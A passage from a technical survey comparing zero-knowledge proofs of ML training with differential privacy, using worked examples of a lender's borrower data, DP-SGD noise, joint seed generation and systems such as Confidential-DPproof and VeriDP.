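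The gatekeeper can avoid this by deciding whether to refuse without looking at the data, using only the questions and the earlier answers. Anyone could then predict the refusal, so it reveals nothing new. Computer scientists call this simulatable auditing, and the reasoning is the same as for the simulator in a zero-knowledge proof. But the gatekeeper has to refuse more often. In the example, it would refuse to give the largest number even if the three numbers were 2, 4 and 9, when the answer would be harmless.

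Refusals are especially revealing when answers come with proofs, because a developer cannot prove something false. If a lender proves to 49 credit bureaus that it used none of their data but declines to do so for the fiftieth, that bureau will suspect that its data was used. The lender could avoid this by deciding whether to answer all such requests or none before it looks at the data, but if it chose to answer, it would have to give even the unfavorable answers.

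### Noise has to be part of the proof

The operator of an ordinary online service can alter its model's outputs without telling users. Carlini and colleagues suggest adding noise to the logits or fake dimensions to the last layer. In one demonstration, they made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024 instead of 768.

A developer that has to prove its answers can't add noise to them informally. Liang and colleagues show that an auditor will reject any value of $v$ other than the true one, except with negligible probability. This stops a developer from exaggerating its model's performance, but it also stops it from changing the last few digits to protect someone's privacy. To add noise, the developer has to make it part of the function it proves, so that the auditor knows how the noise is generated and accepts the noisy result as correct.

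A lender that could choose the random numbers behind the noise might pick ones that make its fairness gap look smaller, and an auditor that knew them could subtract the noise. To prevent both, the lender and auditor can generate the numbers together, as described earlier for training seeds.

An auditor can also reduce the effect of fresh noise by repeating a question. Averaging 100 answers to the same question shrinks the typical error by a factor of ten. The lender can prevent this by always giving the same noisy answer to the same question, but it would have to recognise the question in other forms. For example, an auditor could ask for the number of defaults among all borrowers, then among men, and subtract to get a second estimate of the number among women.

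## How zero knowledge differs from differential privacy

Differential privacy is the standard way to work out how much noise an answer needs. It applies to the answer, such as a proved total, a fairness gap or a full set of weights, while zero knowledge applies to the proof that comes with it.

### The definition of differential privacy

The definition compares neighbouring datasets, which differ in a single record. Let $M$ be a procedure that uses random numbers, such as a noisy count or an entire training run. As Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, state it, $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all neighbours $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

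$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Replacing another record in the table with a certain woman's record must not make any output of $M$ much more likely. These probabilities come only from the random choices inside $M$.

Suppose the lender wants to publish how many of its 1,000 borrowers defaulted. An attacker knows that 220 of the other 999 did, and wants to know whether the woman did too. The true count is 221 if she defaulted and 220 if she didn't. The lender adds a random integer $k$ to the count before publishing it, chosen with probability $\tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 2^{-|k|}$. This noise is 0 a third of the time, 1 or −1 a sixth of the time each, 2 or −2 a twelfth of the time each, and so on.

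The lender publishes 222. The noise was 1 if the woman defaulted, which has a probability of 1/6, and 2 if she did not, which has a probability of 1/12. The published number is therefore twice as likely if she defaulted, and the same factor of two separates the two cases for any other number the lender might have published. So $e^{\varepsilon} = 2$, which makes $\varepsilon$ about 0.69, and $\delta$ is 0. An attacker who put her chance of default at 22% could raise that estimate to at most 36%.

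The $\delta$ allows for rare outputs that break this limit. If the lender's software never produced noise beyond ±10, a published count of 231 would prove that the woman defaulted. If she did default, the software would publish 231 one time in 3,070, so $\delta$ would be 1/3,070.

The definition also limits membership inference. Let $S$ contain all outputs that lead an attacker to declare someone a member. With $\varepsilon = 0.69$ and a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack can catch at most about 2% of members, compared with 37% for the earlier likelihood-ratio attack on the lender's model. A large $\varepsilon$ gives much less protection. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor $e^\varepsilon$ is almost 3,000, so the limit on that attack would be above 100%.

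One person may contribute several records to a dataset. A borrower with three loans may have three records, and changing all of them can change the odds by a factor of up to $e^{3\varepsilon}$. Pillutla and colleagues therefore distinguish protection for single examples from protection for users, where neighbouring datasets differ in everything that one person contributed.

### The two definitions side by side

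| | Zero knowledge | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | A real transcript and a simulated one | The outputs from two neighbouring datasets |
| What it protects | The whole witness, including totals and weights | Any one record, or one person's records |
| Against whom | Usually any efficient verifier, sometimes only an honest one | Anyone, even with unlimited computing power and all the other records |
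| Permitted leakage | Negligible, for example $2^{-40}$ | A factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, often 2 or more, plus $\delta$ |
| What it leaves open | The public statement and the fact that it is true | Whatever the data show about borrowers in general |

The difference in permitted leakage is unavoidable. Mironov, Pandey and colleagues (2009), in *Computational Differential Privacy*, note that the leakage under differential privacy cannot be cryptographically small if the output is to be useful. Suppose the lender insisted on $\varepsilon = 2^{-40}$ and $\delta = 0$. Replacing its 262,144 borrower records with random numbers, one at a time, would change the probability of any given model by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ per replacement, and at most about 1.0000002 in total. The lender would be practically as likely to get the same model from random numbers as from its borrowers' records,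 so the model would be worthless.

A proof transcript can meet the stricter standard because nobody needs to learn anything about borrowers from it.

Differential privacy, however, does little to protect trade secrets. With the noise in the example, the published count is within two of the true count five times out of six, so a rival would learn the lender's default rate almost exactly. A zero-knowledge proof with a committed base score hides that rate completely.

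### One without the other

The lender's proved mean income of €52,000 had no differential privacy. If one of the 1,000 borrowers had earned €1,000 more, the mean would have been €52,001. The answer "€52,000" therefore has probability 1 for one dataset and 0 for its neighbour. These probabilities satisfy the definition only if $\delta$ is 1, and any procedure satisfies it at that value. The proof can still be perfectly zero-knowledge, because the simulator receives €52,000 as part of the public statement.

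A model can also be differentially private when the check on its training is not zero knowledge. Suppose the lender adds enough noise during training to make its weights differentially private, then gives an auditor the borrowers' records and the random seed so that the auditor can repeat the run. This check is not zero knowledge, because the auditor sees the records. But differential privacy still fully protects the borrowers from someone who downloads the model and learns nothing from the auditor.

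Mironov and colleagues describe differential privacy as a question of "what is computed rather than how". A developer that wants to protect its training data has to consider both.

### How the guarantees combine

#### When the weights stay secret

With hiding commitments, the transcripts $T$ and $T'$ of any two tables that fit the same public statement both look like the simulator's output. If efficient tests can tell each from it with an advantage of at most some negligible $\mu$, then every efficient test $A$ satisfies

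$$\big|\Pr[A(T) = 1] - \Pr[A(T') = 1]\big| \le 2\mu$$

This guarantee is differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 2\mu$, but only against efficient observers. It covers even pairs of tables that differ in every record, not just neighbours, and the lender doesn't have to add noise during training.

#### When the lender releases the weights

Released weights need separate protection, usually from DP-SGD. At each step, this algorithm clips each record's gradient to a maximum length $C$, sums the clipped gradients, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation proportional to $C$.

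Anything calculated from the weights alone is as private as the weights, because the calculation doesn't use the data again. This property, called post-processing, covers every attack on the released weights and every score the model gives an applicant. It does not cover new audits of the training data, each of which adds to the total $\varepsilon$.

Post-processing also covers a simulated transcript. Let $W$ be the weights, and let $W'$ and $T'$ be the weights and transcript for a neighbouring dataset. Then, for any efficient test $A$,

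$$\begin{aligned}
\Pr[A(W, T) = 1] &\le \Pr[A(W, \mathrm{Sim}(W)) = 1] + \mu \\
&\le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(W', \mathrm{Sim}(W')) = 1] + \delta + \mu \\
&\le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(W', T') = 1] + \delta + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\mu
\end{aligned}$$

Because the proof is zero knowledge, we can replace the real transcript with a simulated one in the privacy analysis and later switch back. The simulated transcript depends only on the weights, so their differential privacy covers it too. Publishing the proof therefore increases $\delta$ by only $(1 + e^{\varepsilon})\mu$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\mu = 2^{-40}$, the increase is about 3 in a trillion, far below a typical $\delta$ of 1 in 100,000.

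Mironov and colleagues define several versions of computational differential privacy, a guarantee that holds only against efficient observers. In the strictest version, the simulator receives only a differentially private output and has to rebuild everything the adversary saw, as it does here. Their simulation-based versions set $\delta$ to 0, whereas DP-SGD needs a positive $\delta$, which the inequality above includes.

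Restricting the guarantee to efficient observers weakens it little in practice. Computers normally generate noise from a seed, so someone with unlimited computing power could try every seed even if there were no proof.

### Public inputs that break the guarantee

The simulator receives both the public statement and the weights, so the argument works only if the two are differentially private together. Some common public inputs prevent this.

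#### The random seed

Anyone who knows the seed can regenerate the noise and subtract it. In the earlier two-borrower example, an attacker knew one record and recovered the other from the weights after one training step. This version of the example adds an intercept and trains with DP-SGD. The known record is (1, 1, 0) with label 1, and the secret record is (1, 3, 4) with label 0, where the leading 1 in each is for the intercept. The initial weights are zero, and the learning rate is 1.

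Without clipping, the secret record would contribute (0.5, 1.5, 2). Clipping to a length of 0.51 shrinks that to (0.1, 0.3, 0.4) and the known record's contribution to (−0.36, −0.36, 0). If the noise is (0.4, −0.7, 0.2), the three add up to (0.14, −0.76, 0.6), and the lender publishes weights of (−0.07, 0.38, −0.3).

An attacker with the seed can proceed as follows:

1. Multiplying the weights by −2 gives (0.14, −0.76, 0.6).
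2. Subtracting the noise leaves (−0.26, −0.06, 0.4).
3. Subtracting the known borrower's clipped contribution leaves (0.1, 0.3, 0.4).
4. Dividing by the first number gives (1, 3, 4), the secret record. The first number was positive, so the label is 0.

Clipping doesn't help here, because it shortens a contribution without changing its direction. A short secret seed is not much better than a public one, because an attacker can try every possible seed until one leaves a plausible record.

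Two suggestions by Garg and colleagues therefore conflict. They give DP-SGD as an example of training that a developer might want to prove, and they also allow the verifier to generate the randomness. A verifier that generated the randomness for DP-SGD could remove the noise from any weights the developer later released. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) warns that giving the auditor the randomness invalidates differential privacy, so its system uses a jointly generated seed that stays hidden from the auditor.

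*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) is less consistent. In its formal definition, each step's seed is a hash of the training run's identifier, the step number, the batch number and the dataset commitment, all of which are public. A programmer who followed only this definition would produce noise that anyone could recalculate. Observers could then remove the noise from every step, because the paper's detailed protocol lists the previous step's weights as a public input. The detailed protocol fixes the problem by adding a secret random number when calculating the seed.

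#### The number of records

Many researchers define neighbours by adding or removing a record instead of replacing one. An exact public count violates that version of the definition. If the lender has 180,000 borrowers, it publishes "180,000" with probability 1, but without the woman's record it would publish "179,999". As with the exact mean, only $\delta = 1$ would allow this.

Under the replace-one definition, the lender can publish the number of records, because replacing a record does not change it. Shamsabadi and colleagues chose this definition partly for that reason. The definition protects the contents of the woman's record, but not the fact that including her raises the number of records by one.

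A developer must also calculate $\varepsilon$ for the definition of differential privacy it uses, since some definitions consider adding or removing a record and others consider replacing one. Removing a record can shift the sum of the clipped contributions by at most $C$, but replacing it with one that pulls in the opposite direction can shift the sum by $2C$. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) explains that a guarantee of $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ for adding or removing a record implies only $(2\varepsilon, (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\delta)$ for replacing one. An $\varepsilon$ of 1 could become 2, which raises the limit on the change in the odds from a factor of 2.7 to a factor of 7.4.

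Most software libraries calculate $\varepsilon$ for adding or removing records. When Pradhan and colleagues attacked models by replacing records, they measured more leakage than that $\varepsilon$ allows, but no more than the $\varepsilon$ for replacing a record allows. A lender that published its exact count with an $\varepsilon$ from such a library would be justifying the count under one definition and calculating the privacy loss under another.

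Padding can reconcile the two. If the table is padded with zeros to a public bound, removing a borrower means replacing that borrower's row with zeros. Pradhan and colleagues call this zero-out adjacency and treat its guarantee as equivalent in meaning to the guarantee for adding or removing a record. This approach fails only if a single borrower pushes the number of rows over the bound.

Another option is to publish a noisy count. *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a method that splits the total $\varepsilon$ between the count and the other published statistics. In a proof of training, the lender could pad its table to a noisy count if it added enough extra rows that the noise almost never took the count below the true number of rows.

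#### Settings tuned on the data

The $\varepsilon$ of a training run is calculated on the assumption that the developer picked the learning rate and other settings without looking at the data. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, show that settings tuned on the data can reveal information about it. They trained a support vector machine on 40 made-up data points and tuned a setting that controls how heavily the training penalises errors. When they added eight outliers to one class, the best value was about 8, whereas without the outliers such a high value made the model less accurate. Someone who saw the chosen value could tell whether the outliers were in the data.

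The example is deliberately extreme, since outliers made up a sixth of the data. One borrower among 262,144 would rarely change the best learning rate. But differential privacy has to hold for every possible dataset. Papernot and Steinke criticise the common practice of tuning without noise and adding it only in the final run.

Adding noise to every run is not enough either if the developer trains a fixed number of models and keeps the best. Suppose the woman's record halves the chance that any one run produces a bad model. The best of 20 models is bad only if all 20 are bad, so her record makes that outcome $2^{20}$, or about a million, times less likely. The total privacy loss is therefore $20\varepsilon$, compared with $\varepsilon$ for a single run.

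The privacy loss falls sharply if the developer draws the number of runs at random and keeps it secret, because a bad final model might then mean only that the developer happened to train once or twice. Liu and Talwar proved in 2019 that one way of drawing the number reduces the loss to $3\varepsilon$, and Papernot and Steinke found another that reduces it to $2\varepsilon$. In the example, the factor of a million becomes a factor of four. These figures are for $\delta = 0$, and Papernot and Steinke extend the method to DP-SGD with a related measure of privacy loss.

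*Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) shows that a developer can tune the privacy budget itself. It uses a variant of differential privacy in which the stated privacy loss depends on the result the developer releases and is at most double the original budget.

A proof of the final run doesn't cover the search for its settings. In the system of Shamsabadi and colleagues, the developer and the auditor agree on the settings first, and the certificate covers the training that follows. To certify the total privacy loss, the developer would also have to prove the search, including the random choice of how many runs to do. Going by the timings of Garg and colleagues, whose method can reuse the checks on the data, proving 20 runs of ordinary logistic regression would take about four hours, compared with 70 minutes for one run. Tuning the settings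 on public data would be simpler and would add nothing to the privacy loss.

A public seed is harmless while the weights stay secret, because no one can subtract the noise from weights they don't have. An exact count or a tuned learning rate, however, reveals the same information whether or not the lender releases its model.

### Proofs in place of noise in federated learning

In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each one, called a client, trains a local model on its own records and sends it in, and the average of these models becomes the new global model. Local models can leak training data, so clients often add noise to them, which makes the global model less accurate.

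Fu, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* that zero-knowledge proofs allow clients to "bypass" defences such as differential privacy. In each round of their system, the client with the most accurate local model wins the right to lead the averaging. In earlier systems of this kind, clients checked accuracy by running each other's models. Here, each client commits to its model, then receives a test set and proves how many answers the model gets right. They call this a zero-knowledge proof of training, but like zkLLMPoT, it covers only the finished model's performance.

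The proof protects a client's model from the clients that check it. In the tests, a malicious client tried to infer which images another client had trained on. Without the other model's weights, its attack was little better than guessing. Models trained with noise leaked more to the same attacker and were less accurate or less stable.

This comparison favours the proofs, because the attacker saw the weights of the noisy models but not those of the others. Fu and colleagues tested attacks only during the accuracy check, and clients can obtain weights at other points in the process:

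- **The leader's copy.** The leader needs the local models to average them. A curious client with the most accurate model can therefore inspect everyone else's.
- **The file addresses.** Each client posts the address of its local model on IPFS, a public file-sharing network. The protocol includes no step for encrypting the file, so anyone with the address could download it. The address is also an unblinded hash of the file, so people could use it to check guesses about the model.
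- **The global model.** Every client receives it in every round, and can attack it in the same way as any other released weights.

The global model would leak information about the clients' data even if the system fixed the other two problems. Suppose two banks with equal amounts of data train local models $w_1$ and $w_2$. The global model is $W = (w_1 + w_2)/2$, so the first bank can calculate the second bank's model as $2W - w_1$. With 20 clients, 19 would have to pool their models to calculate the last one's, but any one of them could still try membership inference on the global model. A proof of accuracy doesn't change the weights, so it cannot prevent either attack.

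Fu and colleagues also object that attacks have succeeded against models with differential privacy. Such attacks are possible whenever $\varepsilon$ is large, and the definition bounds how successful they can be. Fu and colleagues report the noise level in their experiments but not $\varepsilon$, so it isn't clear how strong a privacy guarantee they compared the proofs with.

Cryptography can, however, reduce the noise that federated learning needs. If each of 20 clients adds enough noise to protect its own model, the noise in the total is $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, times as large as in a single model. If a cryptographic protocol hides the local models even from the leader, the clients can jointly add only as much noise to the total as one client would have added to its own model.

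Mironov and colleagues found a similar improvement when two parties want to count the positions where their secret lists of bits differ. In their protocol with ordinary differential privacy, the noise causes an error that grows with the square root of the lists' length, or about 100 for lists of 10,000 bits. With computational differential privacy, the error stays the same regardless of length, but it never reaches zero.

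## Proving in zero knowledge that training was differentially private

Differential privacy protects the lender's borrowers only if the lender adds the noise, and the lender has a reason not to, because noise makes its model less accurate. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) says a trainer could cheat by skipping the clipping, shrinking the noise, reusing noise, taking larger batches than it declared, or following the rules only in some steps. It also cites a report that one component of Apple's differential privacy system runs with the protection switched off and uploads unprotected data. Honest trainers make mistakes too. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (De Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2025) calls flaws in basic mechanisms and random number generation a critical source of vulnerabilities in real systems.

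Nobody can tell from the result whether the lender added the noise. The published count of 222 defaults in the earlier example could be a true count of 221 plus noise of 1, or a true count of 222 with no noise. The same goes for a model's weights, because noise could have produced almost any weights.

### What a privacy audit can find

Without a proof, an outsider can test the lender's claim by attacking its training procedure. The auditor has the lender train many models, some with a certain record and some without, and tries to tell them apart. Suppose the attack catches a share TPR of the models trained with the record and wrongly flags a share FPR of the others. The definition of differential privacy then implies

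$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR} - \delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

An attack with a true-positive rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 1% shows that $\varepsilon$ is at least about 3. This disproves a claim by the lender that $\varepsilon$ is 1, but it doesn't confirm a claim of 8, because a better attack might find more leakage. Shamsabadi and colleagues mention an audit that found 1.6 for a procedure with a calculated $\varepsilon$ of 8. Narrowing such a gap can take millions of training runs, or access to intermediate weights that the lender wants to keep secret.

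A dishonest trainer can also defeat the audit. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, prove that a procedure can pass every audit of this kind and still provide no privacy. The trainer keeps a secret signing key, and its software checks one part of the dataset for a valid digital signature. The software trains with noise unless it finds a signature, in which case it trains without noise or outputs the data. An auditor without the key has practically no chance of submitting a valid signature, so it sees only the private version. The same trick works on a finished model that answers queries.

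A proof that the lender followed the algorithm gives an upper bound instead, which holds against every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. But the bound relies on the mathematics that turns the training settings into $\varepsilon$, and an audit is still useful for checking that. If an auditor measured an $\varepsilon$ of 3 for a model with a proved $\varepsilon$ of 1, there must be a mistake in the analysis or the software.

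### What the proof has to check

One step of DP-SGD, with learning rate $\eta$ and a batch of $l$ records, is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{l}\Big(\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} g_i \cdot \min\big(1, \tfrac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\big) + z_t\Big)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for record $i$, $C$ is the clipping bound, and $z_t$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ in each weight, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier.

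The lender picks a random batch of records for each training step. This adds privacy because an attacker doesn't know whether a certain woman's record was used in that step. The proof must show that every record in the batch belongs to the committed dataset and was chosen at random, since a lender that chose its own batches could put her record in all of them. VeriDP, the system by Abdolmaleki and colleagues, proves that the records belong to the dataset, but the steps of its published protocol do not check that they were selected using the random seed.

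The next step is clipping. Ordinary training needs only the sum of the gradients, but here the proof must calculate each record's gradient separately, measure its length, and shrink it to length $C$ if it is longer. With $C = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 3$, the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 0.3. A borrower's gradient of length 5 would stand out against that noise, but clipping reduces its length to 0.1.

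Then the proof must show that the noise came from the right distribution. Both Shamsabadi and Abdolmaleki's teams start from two uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 and use the Box–Muller formula:

$$z = \sqrt{-2 \ln u_1}\,\cos(2\pi u_2)$$

If $u_1 = 0.5$ and $u_2 = 0.1$, then $z$ is about 0.95, and multiplying by $\sigma C = 0.3$ gives noise of 0.29. The proof repeats this for every weight in every step.

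Computers can produce only certain noise values, which can subtly leak information. Suppose a crude generator produced only multiples of 0.3 and the lender published a noisy count of 221.3. The true count could be 221, with noise of 0.3, but not 220, because 1.3 is not a multiple of 0.3. Real generators have much smaller gaps between values, but these can still leak information. In *Noisette*, Pang, Garg and colleagues (2026) write that earlier work on certified noise did not address this privacy loss, and they present a protocol that accounts for it in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

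#### From the settings to ε

Once the proof has established the number of steps, anyone can calculate $\varepsilon$. This part is called privacy accounting. In the version that Abdolmaleki and colleagues use, each step has a loss $\varepsilon_\alpha^{(t)}$ that depends on a number $\alpha$, which the person doing the calculation may choose freely:

$$\varepsilon = \min_{\alpha > 1}\Big(\sum_t \varepsilon_\alpha^{(t)} + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha - 1}\Big)$$

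If each record has a small chance $q$ of being in a batch, the privacy loss per step is roughly $\alpha q^2 (e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1)/2$. In one experiment, Shamsabadi and colleagues used batches of 1,024 from 50,000 images, with $\sigma = 3$, 225 steps and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The loss over all the steps is about $0.0055\alpha$, and choosing $\alpha = 47$ gives a rough estimate of 0.26 + 0.25 = 0.51, close to the 0.55 they certified.

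Most of that privacy comes from the random batches. The formula assumes that every step selects each record independently at random. The system by Shamsabadi and colleagues shuffles the records and cuts the result into batches, which they admit does not quite match that assumption. An auditor who gave no credit for random selection would have to count the full loss, $\alpha/(2\sigma^2)$, for each step that used a given image. There are at most five such steps, and the same formula then gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 3.9. They say that their protocol could select records independently with negligible extra computation, which would satisfy the formula's assumption.

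### Noise that neither side controls

The noise has to be unpredictable to the auditor, who could otherwise subtract it, and beyond the lender's control. Shamsabadi and colleagues generate it from a joint seed of the kind described earlier. With four-bit numbers, their version works like this:

1. The lender picks a secret number $k$, say 1011, and sends the auditor a commitment to it.
2. The auditor picks a random number $r$, say 0110, and sends it with a signature covering both $r$ and the commitment.
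3. The lender compares the two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ. The result, 1101, is the seed $s$ for all the shuffling and noise.

The lender fixes $k$ before it sees $r$, so it can't control the seed. The auditor knows $r$ but not $k$, so every seed looks equally likely to the auditor. Later, the lender proves in zero knowledge that it trained with this seed and that the auditor's signature is valid, so it can't substitute an $r$ of its own.

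*Certifying Private Probabilistic Mechanisms* (Bell, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to single coin flips and builds the noise from them. To publish a count with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the lender needs 98 coins. It adds the number of heads to the count and subtracts 49. For each coin, the lender commits to a bit and the auditor replies with a bit of its own. If the auditor's bit is 1, both sides flip the committed bit, which they can do without opening the commitment. The lender must also prove that each committed number is 0 or 1, because otherwise it could skew the count by committing to a number such as −40.

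*Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022) proves that no such protocol with a fixed number of messages can combine statistical zero knowledge with soundness against a prover that has unlimited computing power. Such a protocol would let the two parties generate a fair hidden coin and then reveal it. But by an older theorem, one of two parties with unlimited computing power can always make a public coin land on its preferred side about 71% of the time. A lender that wants to hide its noise permanently must therefore ask the auditor to assume that the lender can't break the commitments.

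#### Trying again until the noise is right

Bell, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that replacing the auditor's random number with a hash, as the Fiat–Shamir method does in other proofs, is insecure for generating noise. The lender can pick a $k$, calculate the seed, look at the result, and try another $k$ if it doesn't like that result. With about a thousand attempts, it could find a seed for which ten bits of the published weights match ten borrowers' default labels.

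VeriDP generates its seed this way, from $k$ and a hash that covers both the commitment to $k$ and some details of the training run. The lender can still try out seeds before it publishes any commitment, and it only has to prove the run it keeps. Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that the commitment stops the lender from changing $k$ and that each new attempt would require a complete new proof, but neither safeguard applies to seeds tried before the commitment is published. They also recommend precautions such as publishing the commitment before training and mixing in public randomness. The attack fails if that randomness appears only after the commitment. Bell, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using time-stamped random bits from the randomness beacon run by NIST, the US standards agency. The seed stays secret even though these bits are public, because $k$ is secret.

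Even with a live auditor, the lender could train a model, dislike it, claim that its computer had crashed, and ask for a new $r$. The definition by Bell, Goldwasser and colleagues accounts for this by weakening the privacy guarantee in proportion to the chance that a session fails. They advise auditors to count failures and stop dealing with anyone who has too many.

### Confidential-DPproof

Shamsabadi and colleagues built the first zero-knowledge proof of DP-SGD, Confidential-DPproof, in 2024. The trainer announces its target $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, agrees the settings with the auditor, commits to the data, and generates the seed as above. It then proves the entire run as one large circuit. The longest runs had these settings and results, with $\delta = 10^{-5}$:

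| | CIFAR-10 (small colour photos) | MNIST (handwritten digits) |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per image | 4,096 | 3,969 |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Clipping bound | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Noise multiplier | 3 | 3.32 |
| Steps | 225 | 55 |
| Test accuracy | 91% | 98% |
| Certified $\varepsilon$ | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Running time | About 100 hours | About 100 hours |

Both models were logistic regressions. For the photos, a neural network trained on other, public images first turned each picture into 4,096 numbers, and the proof covers only the regression on those numbers. Proving the neural network's training would have taken far too long.

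Shorter runs were less accurate but more private. On the photos, the model reached 80% accuracy with $\varepsilon = 0.18$ after 4 hours, and 88% with $\varepsilon = 0.28$ after 25 hours.

Proving the gradients takes nearly all the time. Proving and clipping one gradient with 4,096 numbers takes about 1.5 seconds, so a batch of 1,024 takes 25 minutes and 225 batches take about 94 hours. Proving the noise takes less than 5 seconds per step, or 17 minutes in total. Researchers have since made noise much faster to prove. *VDDP* (2025), for example, reports proofs for one common type of noise that are 50 to 4,000,000 times as fast as earlier ones. This speedup helps a lender publish noisy counts, but it would save little of the 100 hours.

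The certified $\varepsilon$ also needs a correction, because Shamsabadi and colleagues define neighbouring datasets by replacing a record but use an accounting method for adding or removing one. Under the conversion from Pradhan and colleagues, a certified $\varepsilon$ of 0.55 becomes 1.1 for replacing a record, which is still a strong guarantee.

Confidential-DPproof convinces only the auditor who took part, because checking the commitments requires a key that the auditor holds. Abdolmaleki and colleagues write that commitments of this type are not hiding. This seems mistaken, since the auditor's part of each commitment looks random whatever the committed value is.

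### Other models and faster proofs

In *Computational Attestations of Polynomial Integrity Towards Verifiable Machine Learning* (2024), Ray and El Jazmi prove the training of a much simpler model, a straight line that predicts a hospital patient's insurance bill from their age. They add noise to the totals that determine the line's slope and intercept, with $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 0$, and run the program in a zkVM. Their graphics card could handle 175 records at a time, so they split 60,000 records into 343 blocks, proved each one in about 9 seconds, and averaged the lines. Proving took 55 minutes and checking took 47 seconds. The noise raised the average prediction error only slightly, from 9,495.09 to 9,495.12.

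The proof doesn't need a live auditor, but Ray and El Jazmi don't specify who chooses the random numbers behind the noise. If the trainer does, it could pick numbers that make the noise almost zero, and the proof would still be valid.

VeriDP, published in 2026, is meant for settings such as federated learning, where some of the participants may be dishonest. Each client proves every DP-SGD step it takes, and each proof also confirms the one before, as in Kaizen. The organiser checks the final proof before it adds the client's model to the average. Abdolmaleki and colleagues proved 20 batches for three networks, each with $\varepsilon = 2.92$:

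| Network | Weights | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 101,770 | 53 seconds | 3 milliseconds |
| Convolutional network | 421,642 | 3.6 minutes | 2 milliseconds |
| ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 86 minutes | 5 milliseconds |

The final proofs are about 4 kilobytes, however many steps they cover. These are neural networks, unlike the regression in Confidential-DPproof, but 20 batches are a small part of a normal training run. At about 8 seconds per image on one processor core, one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take almost five days for ResNet18.

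Because Confidential-DPproof's circuit includes every step, it would catch a client that skips the noise in some intermediate steps, contrary to another claim by Abdolmaleki and colleagues. VeriDP's advantage is instead that an organiser can check each round as it happens and see which client broke the rules.

#### Changing the training method

The algorithm by Bell, Thudi and colleagues makes the proof smaller. It trains in phases, using half the records in the first, a quarter in the next, and so on. In each phase, the lender searches for the weights with the lowest loss, where the loss includes a penalty for moving far from the previous phase's weights, and then adds noise. The proof leaves out the search. As in the method of Tan and colleagues, it only checks that the slope of the loss is close to zero at the chosen weights, and then that the noise is correct.

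Each record's gradient therefore appears in the proof once. For MNIST, the proof covers 60,000 gradients, compared with 55 × 4,096 = 225,280 for Confidential-DPproof. It took about 3 hours on a laptop, while Confidential-DPproof took 100 hours. The two tests used different hardware and numbers of columns, so the almost fourfold drop in gradients is a fairer measure of the improvement. The method requires a bowl-shaped loss, which rules out ordinary neural networks except for their last layer.

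#### Trusting hardware instead

For larger models, Ge and colleagues don't use zero-knowledge proofs, whose overhead they put at over 1,000 times even for models with 10 million weights. They instead use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the computer's owner can't tamper with. The environment generates the noise, updates the weights, and recalculates a random sample of the gradients that ordinary graphics cards produce. For language models, this increased training time by only 4.4% to 14.9%.

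The assurance is weaker, because the auditor has to trust the processor's manufacturer, and a trainer that forges only a few gradients may escape detection. In the researchers' tests, forging fewer than 50 steps brought little or no gain in accuracy and no measurable increase in membership leakage. They do not claim this holds for every attack.

### What these proofs disclose

A proof of DP-SGD usually makes the following values public, along with the learning rate, the loss function and the type of model.

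| Public value | What the verifier uses it for | What a competitor may learn |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ | They are the claim | The number of records, since trainers often set $\delta$ to one divided by it |
| Clipping bound | Checking the clipping and the noise | The typical length of a gradient, if the lender tuned the bound on its data |
| Noise multiplier | Checking the noise and calculating $\varepsilon$ | How much noise went into the model |
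| Sampling rate | Calculating $\varepsilon$ | The number of records, from the batch size |
| Number of steps | Calculating $\varepsilon$ | How much computation the training took |

The lender could keep some of these secret. The noise grows in proportion to the clipping bound, so $\varepsilon$ doesn't depend on the bound. The lender could commit to the bound and prove that it used the same one for the clipping and the noise. It could also calculate $\varepsilon$ inside the proof and reveal only that the result is below 1, which would hide the noise multiplier, the sampling rate and the exact number of steps. Abdolmaleki and colleagues contradict themselves on whether VeriDP's proofs include this calculation. The proof by Bell, Thudi and colleagues already leaves out the number of optimisation steps, because it doesn't check those steps.

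### What remains unprotected

Differential privacy does not hide facts about people in general. If the lender's model shows that most people with three missed payments default, anyone can conclude that a woman with three missed payments will probably default, even if she never borrowed from the lender. That conclusion may harm her, but it would have been the same without her data.

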